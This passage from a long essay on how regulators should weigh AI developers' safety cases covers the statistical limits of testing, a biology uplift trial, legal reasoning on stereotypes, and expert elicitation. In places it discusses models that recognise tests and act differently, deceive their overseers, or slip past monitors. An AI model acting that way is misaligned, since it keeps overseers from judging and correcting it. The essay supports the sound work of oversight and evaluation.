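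The trials must also resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that test cases have to be statistically representative of the inputs the software will meet in operation, and that the same program can be much more reliable for one user than for another. Attackers make this requirement very hard to meet because they choose their inputs. If one prompt in a million gets past a model's safeguards, a test of 30,000 random prompts has a 97% chance of missing it, but an attacker who finds it can use it at every attempt. And if the model can tell that it is being tested, even a perfect sample of real prompts may not reveal how it would behave in real use.

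Someone also has to recognise each failure. If the program that grades the responses catches only half of the dangerous ones, the upper bound doubles to $6/n$. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote that cheap computing had made very extensive simulated testing feasible, but that the main doubt was now whether one could trust the test set-up and the method of judging the results. Trusting the grading is an even bigger problem for AI, where the grader is often another language model.

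Retraining a model to remove a failure found in testing creates further uncertainty, because the earlier tests that found no failures were run on a different model. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a bad fix can do unlimited damage to reliability, and saw no way to gain confidence in a fix except by running the software for a long time afterwards.

The formula is most useful for the mechanical parts of a safety case. For example, if a training run is supposed to pause when nobody answers an alert, engineers can trigger that alert thousands of times under varied conditions and see whether the run stops. The formula gives much weaker support to the claim that a model won't deceive its users. Even a valid bound depends on the argument around it being sound, and the reviewer has to allow for doubt about that when deciding how much confidence the case deserves.

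### What a costly trial buys

Some questions need human participants. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with sensitive laboratory work. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, and the staff who assessed their work didn't know which group each participant was in.

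The preregistered main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks. In the group with AI, 4 of 77 people completed it (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the other group. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting success by three quarters and with AI more than doubling it. A developer therefore couldn't cite this result as proof that its models don't help.

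The interval is wide because very few participants finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the 6.6% rate they observed without AI, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. By the standard formula, a similar trial would need about 500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that success rate.

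To get more information from the data, the team pooled all five of the trial's tasks in a statistical model. It estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability that AI helps at all is 85.5%. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the team tracked, the share of participants who reached the step was higher in the AI group.

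The pooled estimate is more informative than the main outcome, but the team devised the analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than if they had planned it in advance. A reviewer could reasonably conclude that mid-2025 models were unlikely to make novices like these more than about 2.6 times as likely to succeed at an average task. If the standard the reviewer wrote down earlier requires the developer to rule out a fivefold increase, the trial is good evidence, but it doesn't rule out a doubling.

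The result applies only to the people and models tested. Most participants were undergraduates, they had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access to the models never uploaded an image for analysis. A determined attacker might get more help. The models were also several months old when the results came out in February 2026. Hong and colleagues caution against using the trial to estimate the worst case for frontier models. A developer that cites the trial for a model released since then has to argue that the new model is no more helpful, which the trial can't show.

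The trial was still worth running, because it showed that the judgement available beforehand was wrong. Subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) had forecast that 12% of novices would succeed without AI and 27% with it. They overestimated how many would finish and expected AI to more than double the number. Models had also outscored experts on biology benchmarks, which would have led a reviewer to expect a larger effect than the trial found. Participants' impressions were no more reliable. Over the eight weeks, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people with it became less convinced that it had.

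The developer in the power-grid example therefore can't claim that a trial of non-experts on a replica control system is impossible. It may argue that a trial with enough people to be conclusive would take too long. The reviewer should then ask about a smaller trial that measures how far each person gets, because counting only complete successes provides very little information when success is rare.

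### Claims beyond any feasible test

In the early 1990s, engineers were arguing about whether anyone could demonstrate the reliability demanded of critical software. A much-quoted target for airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini asked what an observer with no prior opinion should believe after watching a system run for $t_0$ hours without failing. Under their assumptions, the probability that it survives another $t$ hours is

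$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 50:50 chance of lasting another 1,000. To establish the same odds for a billion hours, an observer would have to watch it run without failing for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

An observer can reach the conclusion sooner by starting with a favourable opinion, but the conclusion then rests mainly on that opinion. In one example, somebody wants even odds that a system will last a million hours but will test it for only a thousand. They essentially have to believe in the million hours before the test starts. A reviewer can use this to check a safety case that pairs a modest test with a very strong claim. If removing the test barely changes the developer's confidence, the claim rests on judgement.

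A good track record adds less evidence than people tend to think. If a developer's method has worked on all $n$ previous products, and the observer had no prior opinion of it, the probability that it works on the next one is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten safe models, the eleventh still has a 1 in 12 chance of being unsafe. This calculation assumes that the new model is similar in kind to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

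Also in 1993, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long testers should expect to wait to see a single failure in a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. The wait is over a million years with one copy of the system, and still 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. They found an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the wait falls to 16 days.

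AI is not another exception, even though a developer can run far more copies of a model than an aircraft maker can of a flight computer. A million copies would cut the wait to just over a year, but a million copies of one model working through similar simulated tasks are nowhere near a million independent trials in realistic conditions. For the rarest harms, a developer couldn't run enough trials even if they were independent and realistic. Buhl and colleagues sketched a limit of a one in ten million yearly chance of mass death, and under the $3/n$ rule, showing that a model meets it would take 30 million years without an incident.

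Developers may try to reach such figures by multiplying the failure rates of separate safeguards. If a filter misses 1 attack in 1,000 and a monitor also misses 1 in 1,000, together they should miss 1 in a million if they fail independently. They probably don't, since an attack in an obscure code might get past both. Butler and Finelli studied the same reasoning about separately written versions of a program, used together so that an error in one would be caught by the others. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict.

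Testing can't easily establish independence either. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. Engineers could test for 100 years, probably see no joint failure, and conclude that the versions were independent. They would then estimate the system's failure rate at about 3 in 10 billion per hour, when the true rate was several hundred times higher. For the filter and monitor, 10,000 varied attacks without a joint miss would support a combined miss rate of 3 in 10,000, not 1 in a million.

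When evidence of very high reliability can't be obtained, developers can design the wider system so that no single part has to be that reliable. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidance for the British nuclear industry that didn't allow anyone to assume safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Any further reliability had to come from separate safety mechanisms. An AI developer could similarly limit what a model can access, so that a failure of its training or filters does less harm.

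Copying the figure of 1 in 10,000 into AI rules would be a mistake. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini complained that readers kept attributing a fixed limit of this kind to them. What anyone can show depends on the system, the evidence they can collect about it and the state of knowledge about similar systems. They also objected to people who cited their work to argue that certification should rest on good practice alone because a numerical demonstration was infeasible. When the evidence can't support the target, they wanted someone either to refuse the system or to openly set a less strict target, as a political decision about acceptable risk. AI regulators will often hear that a numerical demonstration is infeasible, and this seems to be the right reply.

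### What can stand in for direct evidence

A reviewer who accepts that some evidence can't be obtained still needs to know what to ask for instead. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) grades situations by "epistemic access", meaning whether the system exists and whether anyone can observe and test it in time for the decision. The table lists the paper's four grades, with AI examples added here for illustration.

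| Situation | Example | What the claim can rest on | What the reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system exists and is directly testable | A switch that cuts a model's network access | Measurements, tests and operating experience of the system itself | The answer, within a stated tolerance |
| The system exists, but nobody can test it exhaustively | A finished frontier model | Tests within a known range, plus evidence from similar systems, components and earlier use, and mature theories for extrapolating | Part of the answer, with the remaining doubt stated |
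| The system doesn't exist yet but is of a known kind | The next, larger version of a current model | Predecessors, tests of components, mature theory and established engineering practice | Whether the argument is reasonable, given precedent and theory |
| Nothing like the system has existed | An AI far more capable than any human | Analogies, how often comparable transitions went badly in the past, and theoretical argument | The quality of the reasoning, and of the process by which experts reached agreement |

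There is always some evidence, but it becomes less direct further down the table because more steps separate it from the top-level claim, and people can dispute each step. An engineer who makes the simplifying assumption that a beam is perfectly rigid can measure the resulting error, but nobody can do that for assumptions about a system that doesn't exist. Barrett and colleagues therefore want reviewers to examine the assumptions themselves and ask whether the developer has argued for them or merely asserted them.

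People can test much of what a finished AI model does, so a developer can't justify resting its safety case on expert opinion just by saying that frontier AI is unprecedented. Expert opinion can help extend test results to situations that nobody has tested, but it can't replace tests that the developer could have run.

The decision to train a stronger model is harder to place. Barrett and colleagues put most novel safety-critical engineering in the third row, and note that licensing authorities routinely make high-stakes decisions there about designs that nobody has built. Those authorities can rely on mature theory. In AI, there is good evidence that capability has risen with computing power and data, though Barrett and colleagues question whether this trend will continue. Predictions about honesty are less well supported, as OpenAI found when GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor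 on alignment tests. A forecast of the next model's exam scores may therefore belong in the third row, while a claim that it won't deceive its overseers belongs nearer the fourth. The reviewer should grade each important claim separately, and could ask the developer to record its predictions before the run and compare them with the results.

A developer can also move a decision up the table. Barrett and colleagues recommend adding controls and designing decisions so that people learn as they go, for instance through gradual deployment. They worked through the example of an invented robotics firm that wants an AI agent to write code for machines that work alongside people. They built the safety case around controls on what the agent's code could do, rather than trying to prove that the agent would never scheme against the firm.

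They also found that such a firm would benefit from a safety case for the underlying model, which frontier developers don't currently make available to customers. The customer can't get this evidence but the model's developer can, so a regulator with authority over both should ask the developer for it before accepting the customer's judgement instead.

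## Telling a reasoned inference from a stereotype or an impression

When a developer can't obtain evidence in time, it has to rely on judgement, and the reviewer has to decide whether that judgement deserves any weight. Suppose a developer can't finish a full trial to test whether its smallest model could help a non-expert attack a power grid. It could write any of the following in its safety case.

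- "We've worked with language models for years, and this one doesn't worry us." This is an impression, meaning a conclusion that someone holds on general experience or feeling, without stating grounds that anyone else can check.
- "Small models are harmless, and this is a small model." This is a stereotype, meaning a generalisation about a class that someone applies to one member without checking that the generalisation is sound or that the member fits it.
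- "We tested nine models of this size, and all of them lost track of an attack after about 10 steps. Attacks on real control systems take about 40. This model has the same design and no extra training in security, so we expect it to lose track too. We'd be wrong if it finished any of our 20-step exercises." This is a reasoned judgement, or reasoned inference, meaning a conclusion beyond the data whose author states the grounds and the steps, so that another person can check and challenge them.

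Any of these judgements could turn out to be right or wrong. Small models may be harmless, as the stereotype holds, and the developer that tested nine models may be mistaken about the tenth, perhaps because that model picked up security skills from code in its training data. The judgements differ in their grounds and in how they can be corrected. If the reviewer knows of a small model that once completed a 30-step attack, the developer that gave reasons has to explain that case or withdraw its claim, while the developer with only an impression can reply that it still isn't worried.

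Experienced engineers sometimes sense trouble before they can say why, and their unease is a good reason to investigate. If an engineer has a record of correct predictions, that record is itself evidence that the reviewer can check. But the reviewer can't tell from a sentence in a safety case whether its author has this ability.

Reviewers also can't reject every claim that generalises about a class, because the reasoned judgement above generalises too. Courts have faced this difficulty for decades, mostly in cases where an employer or official excluded a group of people from dangerous work on safety grounds. The judges rarely had hard data about the individual concerned, and had to decide whether to uphold the safety judgement without it.

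### The same rule on different grounds

The borough of Etobicoke, Ontario, made its firefighters retire at 60 under an agreement with their union, and two of them complained of age discrimination. In *Ontario Human Rights Commission, Dunlop, Hall and Gray v. Borough of Etobicoke* (1982), the Supreme Court of Canada required the employer to prove that the age limit was a genuine requirement of the job. A board of inquiry had found that the borough hadn't proved it. Two Ontario courts then sided with the borough, but the Supreme Court thought the board had assessed the evidence correctly and restored its decision. The Court also held that a union agreement couldn't override the protection against discrimination. The agreement showed that both sides had accepted the age limit, which isn't evidence that firefighters become unsafe at 60.

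In 2008 an Ontario tribunal upheld the same age limit for firefighters in London, Ontario. According to the law firm Goldblatt Partners' summary of the decision, *Mandatory retirement for firefighters not discriminatory, Tribunal holds* (2008), the city and the union brought expert evidence that the risk of heart attacks and similar events rises dramatically with age, and that fighting fires raises it further. Individual tests could predict this risk better than age did, but no research showed that they would work for firefighters, given the particular strains of the job.

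Both employers reached the same conclusion, but London could explain what goes wrong in an older firefighter's body, why the job makes it worse, and why it didn't test firefighters individually instead. The tribunal also took into account that retiring firefighters got an unreduced pension. The pension may make the rule fairer, but it isn't evidence that the rule makes anyone safer. A reviewer should watch for similar additions to a safety case, such as a developer's promise to compensate victims.

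These cases are more useful as examples of reasoning than as precedents, because the law has been inconsistent. In *The Heavy Hand of the Law*, Klassen and Gillin (2010) describe the Supreme Court of Canada's rulings on retirement as apparently contradictory, since in 1990 it allowed universities to force staff to retire at 65. It also upheld mandatory retirement at 60 for police officers in *Large v. Stratford (City) et al* (1995). In that case, the employer did not have to show that it had sincerely believed the policy was necessary for safety, provided that it had adopted the policy in good faith.

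So an employer could win with reasons it didn't have when it acted. This seems right when judging the quality of the argument, and a reviewer should likewise judge a late argument on its merits. But someone who looks for reasons after making a decision seldom looks for reasons against it, so late arguments need closer checking.

### When a class can stand in for a test

Western Air Lines made its flight engineers retire at 60. A flight engineer monitors an instrument panel and takes the controls only if illness or injury disables both pilots. The FAA barred people over 60 from serving as pilots but had refused to set an age limit for flight engineers. In 1978, two Western captains who were turning 60 asked to become flight engineers, and the airline turned them down. They and a flight engineer whom Western had forced to retire sued the airline, and a jury found for them. In *Western Air Lines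 v. Criswell* (1985), the US Supreme Court upheld the verdict.

The court allowed an employer to use age as a proxy for fitness if it had a factual basis for believing that all or substantially all people over the age limit would be unsafe, or if it could show that judging people individually was impossible or highly impractical. The court took this test from a case about a bus company that refused to hire drivers over 40. The company won because the trial judge found that medical examinations couldn't pick out the unsafe drivers.

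Western wanted a weaker test that required only "a rational basis in fact" for its belief. The court refused, pointing out that retirement at any age under 70 might well be rational. Similarly, a developer can nearly always find a rational basis for thinking its model is safe. Western lacked a good reason for relying on a person's age instead of examining the person.

Western's expert, a former senior FAA doctor, testified that nobody could predict which people over 60 would have a heart attack. Experts for the other side disagreed, and Western argued that when qualified experts disagree, an employer may choose the more cautious view. The court replied that this wrongly gave all expert opinion equal weight. In seven years at the FAA, the doctor had never proposed an age limit for flight engineers. Airlines and the FAA already examined pilots with heart disease or alcoholism individually,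 and let some of them fly again. Several large airlines employed flight engineers over 60, and their safety records were no worse. The Western official who made the decision had applied the pension plan, and he admitted that he knew of no safety rationale for the rule.

Western also relied on the FAA's age limit for pilots. The court treated that limit as relevant but not conclusive, because its weight depended on the evidence behind it and how closely the two jobs matched. When a developer argues from its previous model, a reviewer similarly has to consider the evidence about that model and how closely the new one matches it.

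The airline still didn't have to wait for a crash to prove it right. The court expected employers to err on the side of caution in a close case, and thought that a jury would usually defer to an airline whose argument had a credible basis, which Western's lacked.

Officials in British Columbia made a similar mistake with Terry Grismer, a mining truck driver. They cancelled his licence after a stroke destroyed most of his left-side peripheral vision in both eyes. According to the Council of Canadians with Disabilities' *Grismer Case Factum*, a brief supporting him, officials followed a physicians' guide that treated his condition as incompatible with driving any vehicle. They had sometimes relaxed their general requirement of a 120-degree field of vision, but never for people with his condition. They also didn't check whether he could make up for the loss by moving his head and eyes or wearing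 prism glasses, which he had learned to use well. Britain, Japan and at least 30 US states would have given him a licence.

The officials' generalisation may well have been true of most people with the condition. In a Swedish study that the province submitted, only a minority of people with lost vision could compensate for it. But Grismer might have belonged to that minority, and there were ways to test whether he did. The Western Producer's *Health concerns and driver's licence requirements* describes him using prisms and truck mirrors in driving tests. He also argued that people with other conditions could get licences with even less peripheral vision than he had. If the officials were concerned about how much a driver could see, they weren't applying that standard consistently.

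A human rights adjudicator found that the province hadn't shown that its standard tracked the ability to drive, and that the expense of road tests didn't excuse ignoring them. An appeal court disagreed, saying there was no evidence that individual testing was practical. In December 1999, after Grismer's death, his estate won at the Supreme Court of Canada in *Terry Grismer, Estate v. British Columbia Council of Human Rights, et al*. *Determining fitness to drive* (Gillespie, 2010) summarised the ruling for doctors as requiring licensing authorities to go by what a driver can actually do and not simply by the diagnosis.

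Three months earlier, the Supreme Court of Canada had also decided *British Columbia (Public Service Employee Relations Commission) v. BCGSEU* (1999), a case about a fitness test for forest firefighters that women found harder to pass than men. According to vLex's summary, the court required an employer to show that it couldn't accommodate individuals without undue hardship. The law firm Emond Harnden reports that an expert in the dispute said most women could reach the standard with training. The arbitrator rejected this impression, which may have been correct, as anecdotal and unsupported by scientific data.

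### How much evidence the reasons need

Judges don't require data for every step of an argument. In the UK Supreme Court case *Seldon v Clarkson Wright and Jakes (A Partnership)* (2012), a solicitor had to leave his firm's partnership at the end of the year in which he turned 65. The firm said the rule helped it plan for vacancies and keep younger lawyers who hoped to become partners. An appeal tribunal seems to have accepted that any fixed retirement age would do this. People can see without a survey that a known leaving date makes a vacancy easier to predict.

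The firm also wanted to spare older partners the indignity of performance reviews. That aim depended on the assumption that partners' performance drops at around 65, and the appeal tribunal found no evidence that it does. The tribunal sent the case back because it couldn't tell whether the other aims justified the rule by themselves.

Safety cases contain both kinds of claim. If a developer has shown that a computer has no connection to any network, it can deduce that a model on that computer can't send emails. But a claim that models below a certain size can't plan an attack is like the claim about 65-year-olds, because only observation can show that the threshold is at that size.

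British tribunals have been fairly lenient about documentation. In the redundancy case *Magoulas v Queen Mary University of London*, reported by Employment Cases Update, the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that the university had no duty to present evidence that it had considered alternatives. A regulator should be stricter, because it can tell developers in advance what to record.

The tribunals have been less forgiving of missing reasoning. Employment Cases Update's *Dutton v The Governing Body of Woodslee Primary School & Anor* concerns a teacher whose school insisted that she work a full five-day week. The first tribunal identified the right questions, said they weren't easy, and then concluded in one line that the requirement was proportionate. The teacher appealed and won. Safety cases can have the same fault. A developer might spend ten pages on the relevant risk factors and then say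 in one sentence that, on balance, it considers the risk acceptable.

Accurate reasons can also fail to support a conclusion. In the Employment Appeal Tribunal's *London Ambulance Service NHS Trust v I Sodola (Debarred)* (2026), a tribunal had inferred race discrimination from a delay in giving feedback, and the appeal judge ruled that the facts it had found couldn't logically support that inference. The same applies to statistics. In the Employment Appeal Tribunal's *Mr Rafiqul Islam v Loomis UK Ltd* (2025), the judge accepted that statistics could be enough in a suitable case, but found that the ones the claimant relied on weren't.

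Courts sometimes settle for less. Pinard (2000), in *Uncertainty and Risks*, discusses Canadian constitutional cases in which judges accepted a rational basis or resorted to common sense. A regulator has less excuse to do this, because it can usually ask for more evidence, while a court has to decide the dispute on the evidence it has.

### Six questions for a developer's judgement

Most of these questions come from the cases. The last follows from the definition of a reasoned judgement, since a judgement that no finding could change isn't open to challenge.

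1. Which observed cases support the judgement? The developer should name the models, tests or incidents so that the reviewer can look them up.
2. What mechanism links those cases to this system? The London firefighters' employer pointed to the heart. "Small models are harmless" offers no mechanism.
3. Why did the developer choose this comparison class, and what would follow from the other plausible ones?
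4. Which differences between this system and the observed cases could matter, and how has the developer dealt with them? The age limit for pilots counted for less in the flight engineers' case because the jobs differed.
5. Could the developer have tested this system itself? If it could, it should have done so or explained why not.
6. What finding would make the developer change its mind?

An impression usually fails the first question, while a stereotype often passes it because it is based on some observed cases. The stereotype then fails the questions about class, differences and testing.

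If a developer objects to the fifth question by saying that its tests are unreliable, a regulator can reply that tests don't have to be perfect to be better than a generalisation about a class. Canada's Supreme Court made this point in a case about judging the risk that individuals pose, saying that "certainty cannot be the standard" (quoted in a Canadian committee record on openparliament.ca).

A more serious worry is that the list rewards good writing. A large developer can pay people to write six fluent answers in support of a decision it has already made. The reviewer should therefore check the answers, for example by looking up a named case or searching for one the developer left out. The sixth answer is the hardest to fake, because the developer has to commit to a finding that would change its mind, and the reviewer can then look for that finding.

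The third question raises what philosophers and statisticians call the reference-class problem. Any system belongs to many classes, and these can give very different estimates of risk. To take an example with invented numbers, suppose a developer wants to release an update that gives its model new tools. Across the industry, 4 of the last 80 updates (5%) caused a serious new problem. Among updates that added tools, 3 of 10 (30%) did. This developer's last five updates caused none. The new update belongs to all three classes, and the developer will naturally prefer the one with no failures.

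Choosing the narrowest class doesn't solve the problem, because a narrower class resembles the system more closely but contains fewer cases. Five updates without a failure are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 45%. The reviewer also can't simply measure which class is most similar to the system, since Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to do this for software.

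The reviewer can work out the answer under each plausible class. If the case meets the standard of proof under all of them, the choice of class doesn't matter. If it meets the standard under only some, the reviewer should choose the class based on what caused the failures. If the tools themselves caused the three failures, the reviewer should use the class of updates that added tools, and the developer's clean record on updates without tools is very little evidence. If the failures came from a training method that this developer doesn't use, the developer has a good argument for leaving them out.

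When people form an impression, they tend to judge how likely something is by how much it resembles a typical example, and rarely work through classes like this. Psychologists call this habit the representativeness heuristic. An engineer who spends an afternoon with the new model, and finds that it talks and refuses requests just like the old one, will tend to think it is as safe as the old one. Suppose that 10% of updates contain a serious flaw, and that after an afternoon's use 90% of flawed updates and 95% of sound ones seem just like their predecessors. Finding the new model familiar then lowers the chance of a flaw only from 10% to about 9.5%, because flawed updates seem familiar nearly as often as sound ones do.

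### One argument made twice

Inferences from an earlier model deserve particular care because developers rely on them so often. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, note that many AI safety arguments are comparative. The developer shows that a system is no worse than some baseline, rather than that it is safe, and often nobody has formally certified the baseline.

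A developer is offering an impression when it argues, "This model is a modest update of one that ran for six months without a serious incident, so we expect it to be safe."

It may be true, but "modest" could refer to the cost of the training, the size of the change in test scores or just the version number. None of these shows how far the model's behaviour has changed. Lee and colleagues warn that fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and new ways of prompting can both change a model's behaviour qualitatively. The developer also doesn't say who was looking for incidents or who would have recognised one. Even if the developer would have noticed every incident, six months without a serious one would rule out only rates above about one every two months, at 95% confidence. "Safe" also covers harms ranging from bad tax advice to attacks on power grids.

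To turn this into a reasoned inference, the developer first has to narrow the claim. Suppose the new model is the old one with three more weeks of training on accounting tasks and the ability to open spreadsheets. The developer now claims only that when customers use the new model on the developer's servers behind the same filters, it won't give non-experts more help attacking control systems than the old one did. The developer's answers to the six questions might look like this, again with invented details.

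| Question | What the developer writes |
|---|---|
| Observed cases | Over six months our monitor flagged 140 attempts to get this kind of help, and staff who read them found none that succeeded. We also planted 200 fake attempts, and the monitor caught 180. |
| Mechanism | The model's hacking skill comes mostly from its original training, and the new training data contains almost no code. Extra training can weaken a model's refusals, so this argument covers skill only. |
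| Comparison class | We compare it with our six earlier updates for office tasks, none of which raised hacking scores. Among all 19 of our updates, two did, both after training on code. |
| Relevant differences | Spreadsheets can hide instructions, so we repeated our refusal tests with the harmful requests inside spreadsheets. |
| Individual testing | We ran all our hacking exercises on the new model. We didn't repeat our trial with human participants, which takes four months. |
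| What would change the conclusion | If the new model solves one exercise that the old one failed, or refuses noticeably fewer harmful requests, we'll run the full evaluation before release. |

The reviewer can raise several defeaters against this version, and the developer can answer each with a fact. The monitor missed a tenth of the fake attempts, and real attackers may hide their intentions better than the staff who wrote the fakes. "Noticeably fewer" needs a number. The developer may have missed code in the training data, perhaps in spreadsheet formulas. The six clean months were the only evidence in the original sentence, and they are now one piece of evidence among several.

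The conclusion could still be false, as it would have been for GPT-6.1 Astra. The name suggested a small change, but OpenAI tested the new model and found that alignment had declined. Even a careful inference from the old model would probably have missed this. That is a good reason to treat the fifth question as the most important for updates, since a developer can usually rerun its existing tests in days.

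### What carries over from discrimination law

In the court cases, an impression kept someone out of a job or off the road, and the law protected that person's right to be judged on their actual abilities. A model has no such right, and in a safety case the developer uses the impression to justify deploying it.

A developer can't ask for the leeway that the US Supreme Court gave to airlines. An airline that retired a flight engineer in a close case made the cockpit safer, if anything, but a developer that decides a close case in its own favour exposes other people to the risk.

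Regulators should be strict about impressions because the developer bears the burden of proof. The US Supreme Court was strict for a different reason. Congress had meant the exception for age limits to be extremely narrow, and its aim was to protect older workers, not to apply a theory of evidence. So the fact that judges rejected impressions that erred towards safety doesn't show that regulators should be even quicker to reject impressions that err towards danger.

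The questions about whether an inference holds up still apply to an AI developer's safety case, because they don't depend on who gains from the answer. Asking whether a rule for pilots is evidence about flight engineers is like asking whether one model's record is evidence about the next model.

Western had to persuade the jury only that individual testing was more likely than not to be impractical. A reviewer considering a broad release needs a much higher standard of proof, so a judgement can do well on all six questions and still not justify the release.

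The legal preference for individual treatment applies only partly to AI models, because banning every driver with a certain diagnosis is unfair to drivers, but a blanket rule is not unfair to a model. British law is already fairly tolerant of general rules. According to Brightmine's *Seldon v Clarkson Wright & Jakes (a partnership)* (2012), an employer that has justified a retirement age for its workforce doesn't have to justify each retirement separately. The adjudicator in Grismer's case kept the 120-degree standard to decide which drivers needed an individual assessment. A regulator could similarly set a capability threshold and require a full evaluation of every model above it, without claiming that all of those models are dangerous.

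A developer can run a thousand copies of a model through a simulated emergency, whereas nobody can induce a heart attack in a flight engineer to test how he copes. Developers will therefore seldom be able to claim that individual testing is impractical. But testing a model is harder in other ways, because the model may recognise the test and any change to the model makes the results out of date. Lee and colleagues point out that companies building on someone else's model may not control when it changes.

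Regulators form impressions too. Suppose an official writes that any model this good at programming is an accident waiting to happen. She should answer the same six questions, including which models she has in mind, how programming skill would lead to the accident, why other models that program well have caused no trouble, and what test result would reassure her. If she can't, she is applying a stereotype, even if her claim sounds prudent.

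What an official may do when the evidence leaves her unsure depends on the decision. Canadian law on people found not criminally responsible because of mental disorder shows one extreme. In *Winko v British Columbia* (1999), Canada's Supreme Court held that nobody may presume such a person to be dangerous. If the evidence leaves the review board unsure, the Ontario Review Board explains, it must discharge the person outright. Under a safety-case regime, the same uncertainty leads to refusal. The official can therefore withhold approval without proving that the model is dangerous, as long as she shows which step of the developer's argument fails.

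She needs more than that to claim that the model is dangerous, for instance when trying to persuade a minister to withdraw a model that people already use. A Canadian judgment quoted by Alexi, a legal research company, gives a sensible minimum. Evidence of a risk has to show that the risk is real and not speculative, though the risk doesn't have to be large. This is compatible with HSE's willingness to disregard likelihood when the consequences are very serious, as long as the official can describe a credible way the harm could happen.

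*Winko* requires the review board to look for evidence both for and against release, even if nobody presents it, and this duty suits regulators well. In most safety cases nobody argues against the developer, so the regulator itself has to look for evidence against approval. If an official has only a feeling of unease, she can turn it into a specific question for the developer, such as whether the model has ever written working attack code without being asked, and judge the case on the answer.

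## Using expert judgement as evidence

A developer can explain all the reasons for a judgement and the reviewer may still have to take somebody's word for it. In the power-grid example, a security engineer may say that the capture-the-flag exercises resemble real attacks simply because they seem similar to her. Her opinion is evidence if people like her tend to be right about such questions, so the reviewer has to find out whether they do.

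### When intuition deserves weight

The psychologist Gary Klein studied fire commanders who made good decisions without being able to explain them. Daniel Kahneman studied professionals whose confident predictions were often little better than guesses. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the two compared their views and found that they mostly agreed. They would trust an expert's intuition under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that the cues a person notices reliably predict what happens next. The person must also have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. An experienced nurse on a newborn ward meets both conditions, while someone who forecasts politics decades ahead meets neither.

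Kahneman and Klein warned against judging an intuition by how confident the expert feels, because people also feel confident in environments where there is nothing reliable to learn.

Some AI work meets both conditions. An analyst who reads a hundred security alerts a day, and learns by evening which ones were real, should become good at spotting real ones. Red-teamers find out within seconds whether they have got past a model's safeguards, although a new model every few months makes some of what they learnt obsolete. But nobody has had feedback on whether an AI model could keep its intentions hidden from its overseers for a year, or on how many people could use a model to take down a power grid.

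The same expert may make both sorts of judgement. A red-teamer can be excellent at predicting whether a prompt will get past a filter, but no better than anyone else at predicting whether the resulting instructions would damage a substation. Kahneman and Klein noted that people with such uneven skill often don't know where it ends. A reviewer therefore learns less from an expert's long CV than from how often she has made exactly this kind of judgement and how soon she found out whether she was right.

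### How well experts have judged AI so far

Experts sometimes get plenty of feedback, but not on the question they are asked to judge. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers working on code they knew well. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each of 246 tasks. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed the saving had been 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI. They had learnt quickly whether their code worked, but never how long a task done with AI would have taken without it, or vice versa.

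The slowdown finding is probably out of date. When METR repeated the trial with later tools, it estimated that returning developers saved about 18% of their time, though the confidence interval included no effect. METR considered this estimate unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI. The original trial is still good evidence that skilled people can misjudge how AI affects their own work, but a reviewer shouldn't cite it as evidence that AI slows programmers down today.

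Experts have also been poor at forecasting AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for specialists and superforecasters, and in 2025 it compared some of their forecasts with what had happened. The specialists gave AI about a 9% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave it about 2%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated how well models would do on several benchmarks.

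Forecasters have underestimated how well AI models would score, but in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues they overestimated what people would achieve using models. A reviewer therefore can't correct for expert error just by revising estimates upwards. It's hard to say in advance which way experts will err on a new question, so it's better to collect their opinions more carefully and check them against results.

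### Collecting the opinions

When a safety case relies on expert opinion, the reviewer should ask how the developer collected it. Established procedures such as the Delphi method and the IDEA protocol differ in detail, but a sound procedure would run roughly as follows.

1. Choose the experts. The developer writes down what knowledge the question needs and then finds people who have it, including some from outside the company and somebody known to disagree. It records what each of them stands to gain.
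2. Ask a precise question. "Could the model help someone attack a grid?" leaves each expert to imagine a different attacker. A better question is, "If 100 people with no security training each had this model and a realistic copy of a substation's control system for two weeks, how many would manage to cut the power?"
3. Collect first estimates in private, each with a range.
4. Collect the reasons in writing before anyone has seen the other answers.
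5. Hold a discussion, led by someone who doesn't work for the team that wants the release. The experts see all the estimates and reasons without names.
6. Collect revised estimates, again in private, so that nobody has to back down in front of colleagues.
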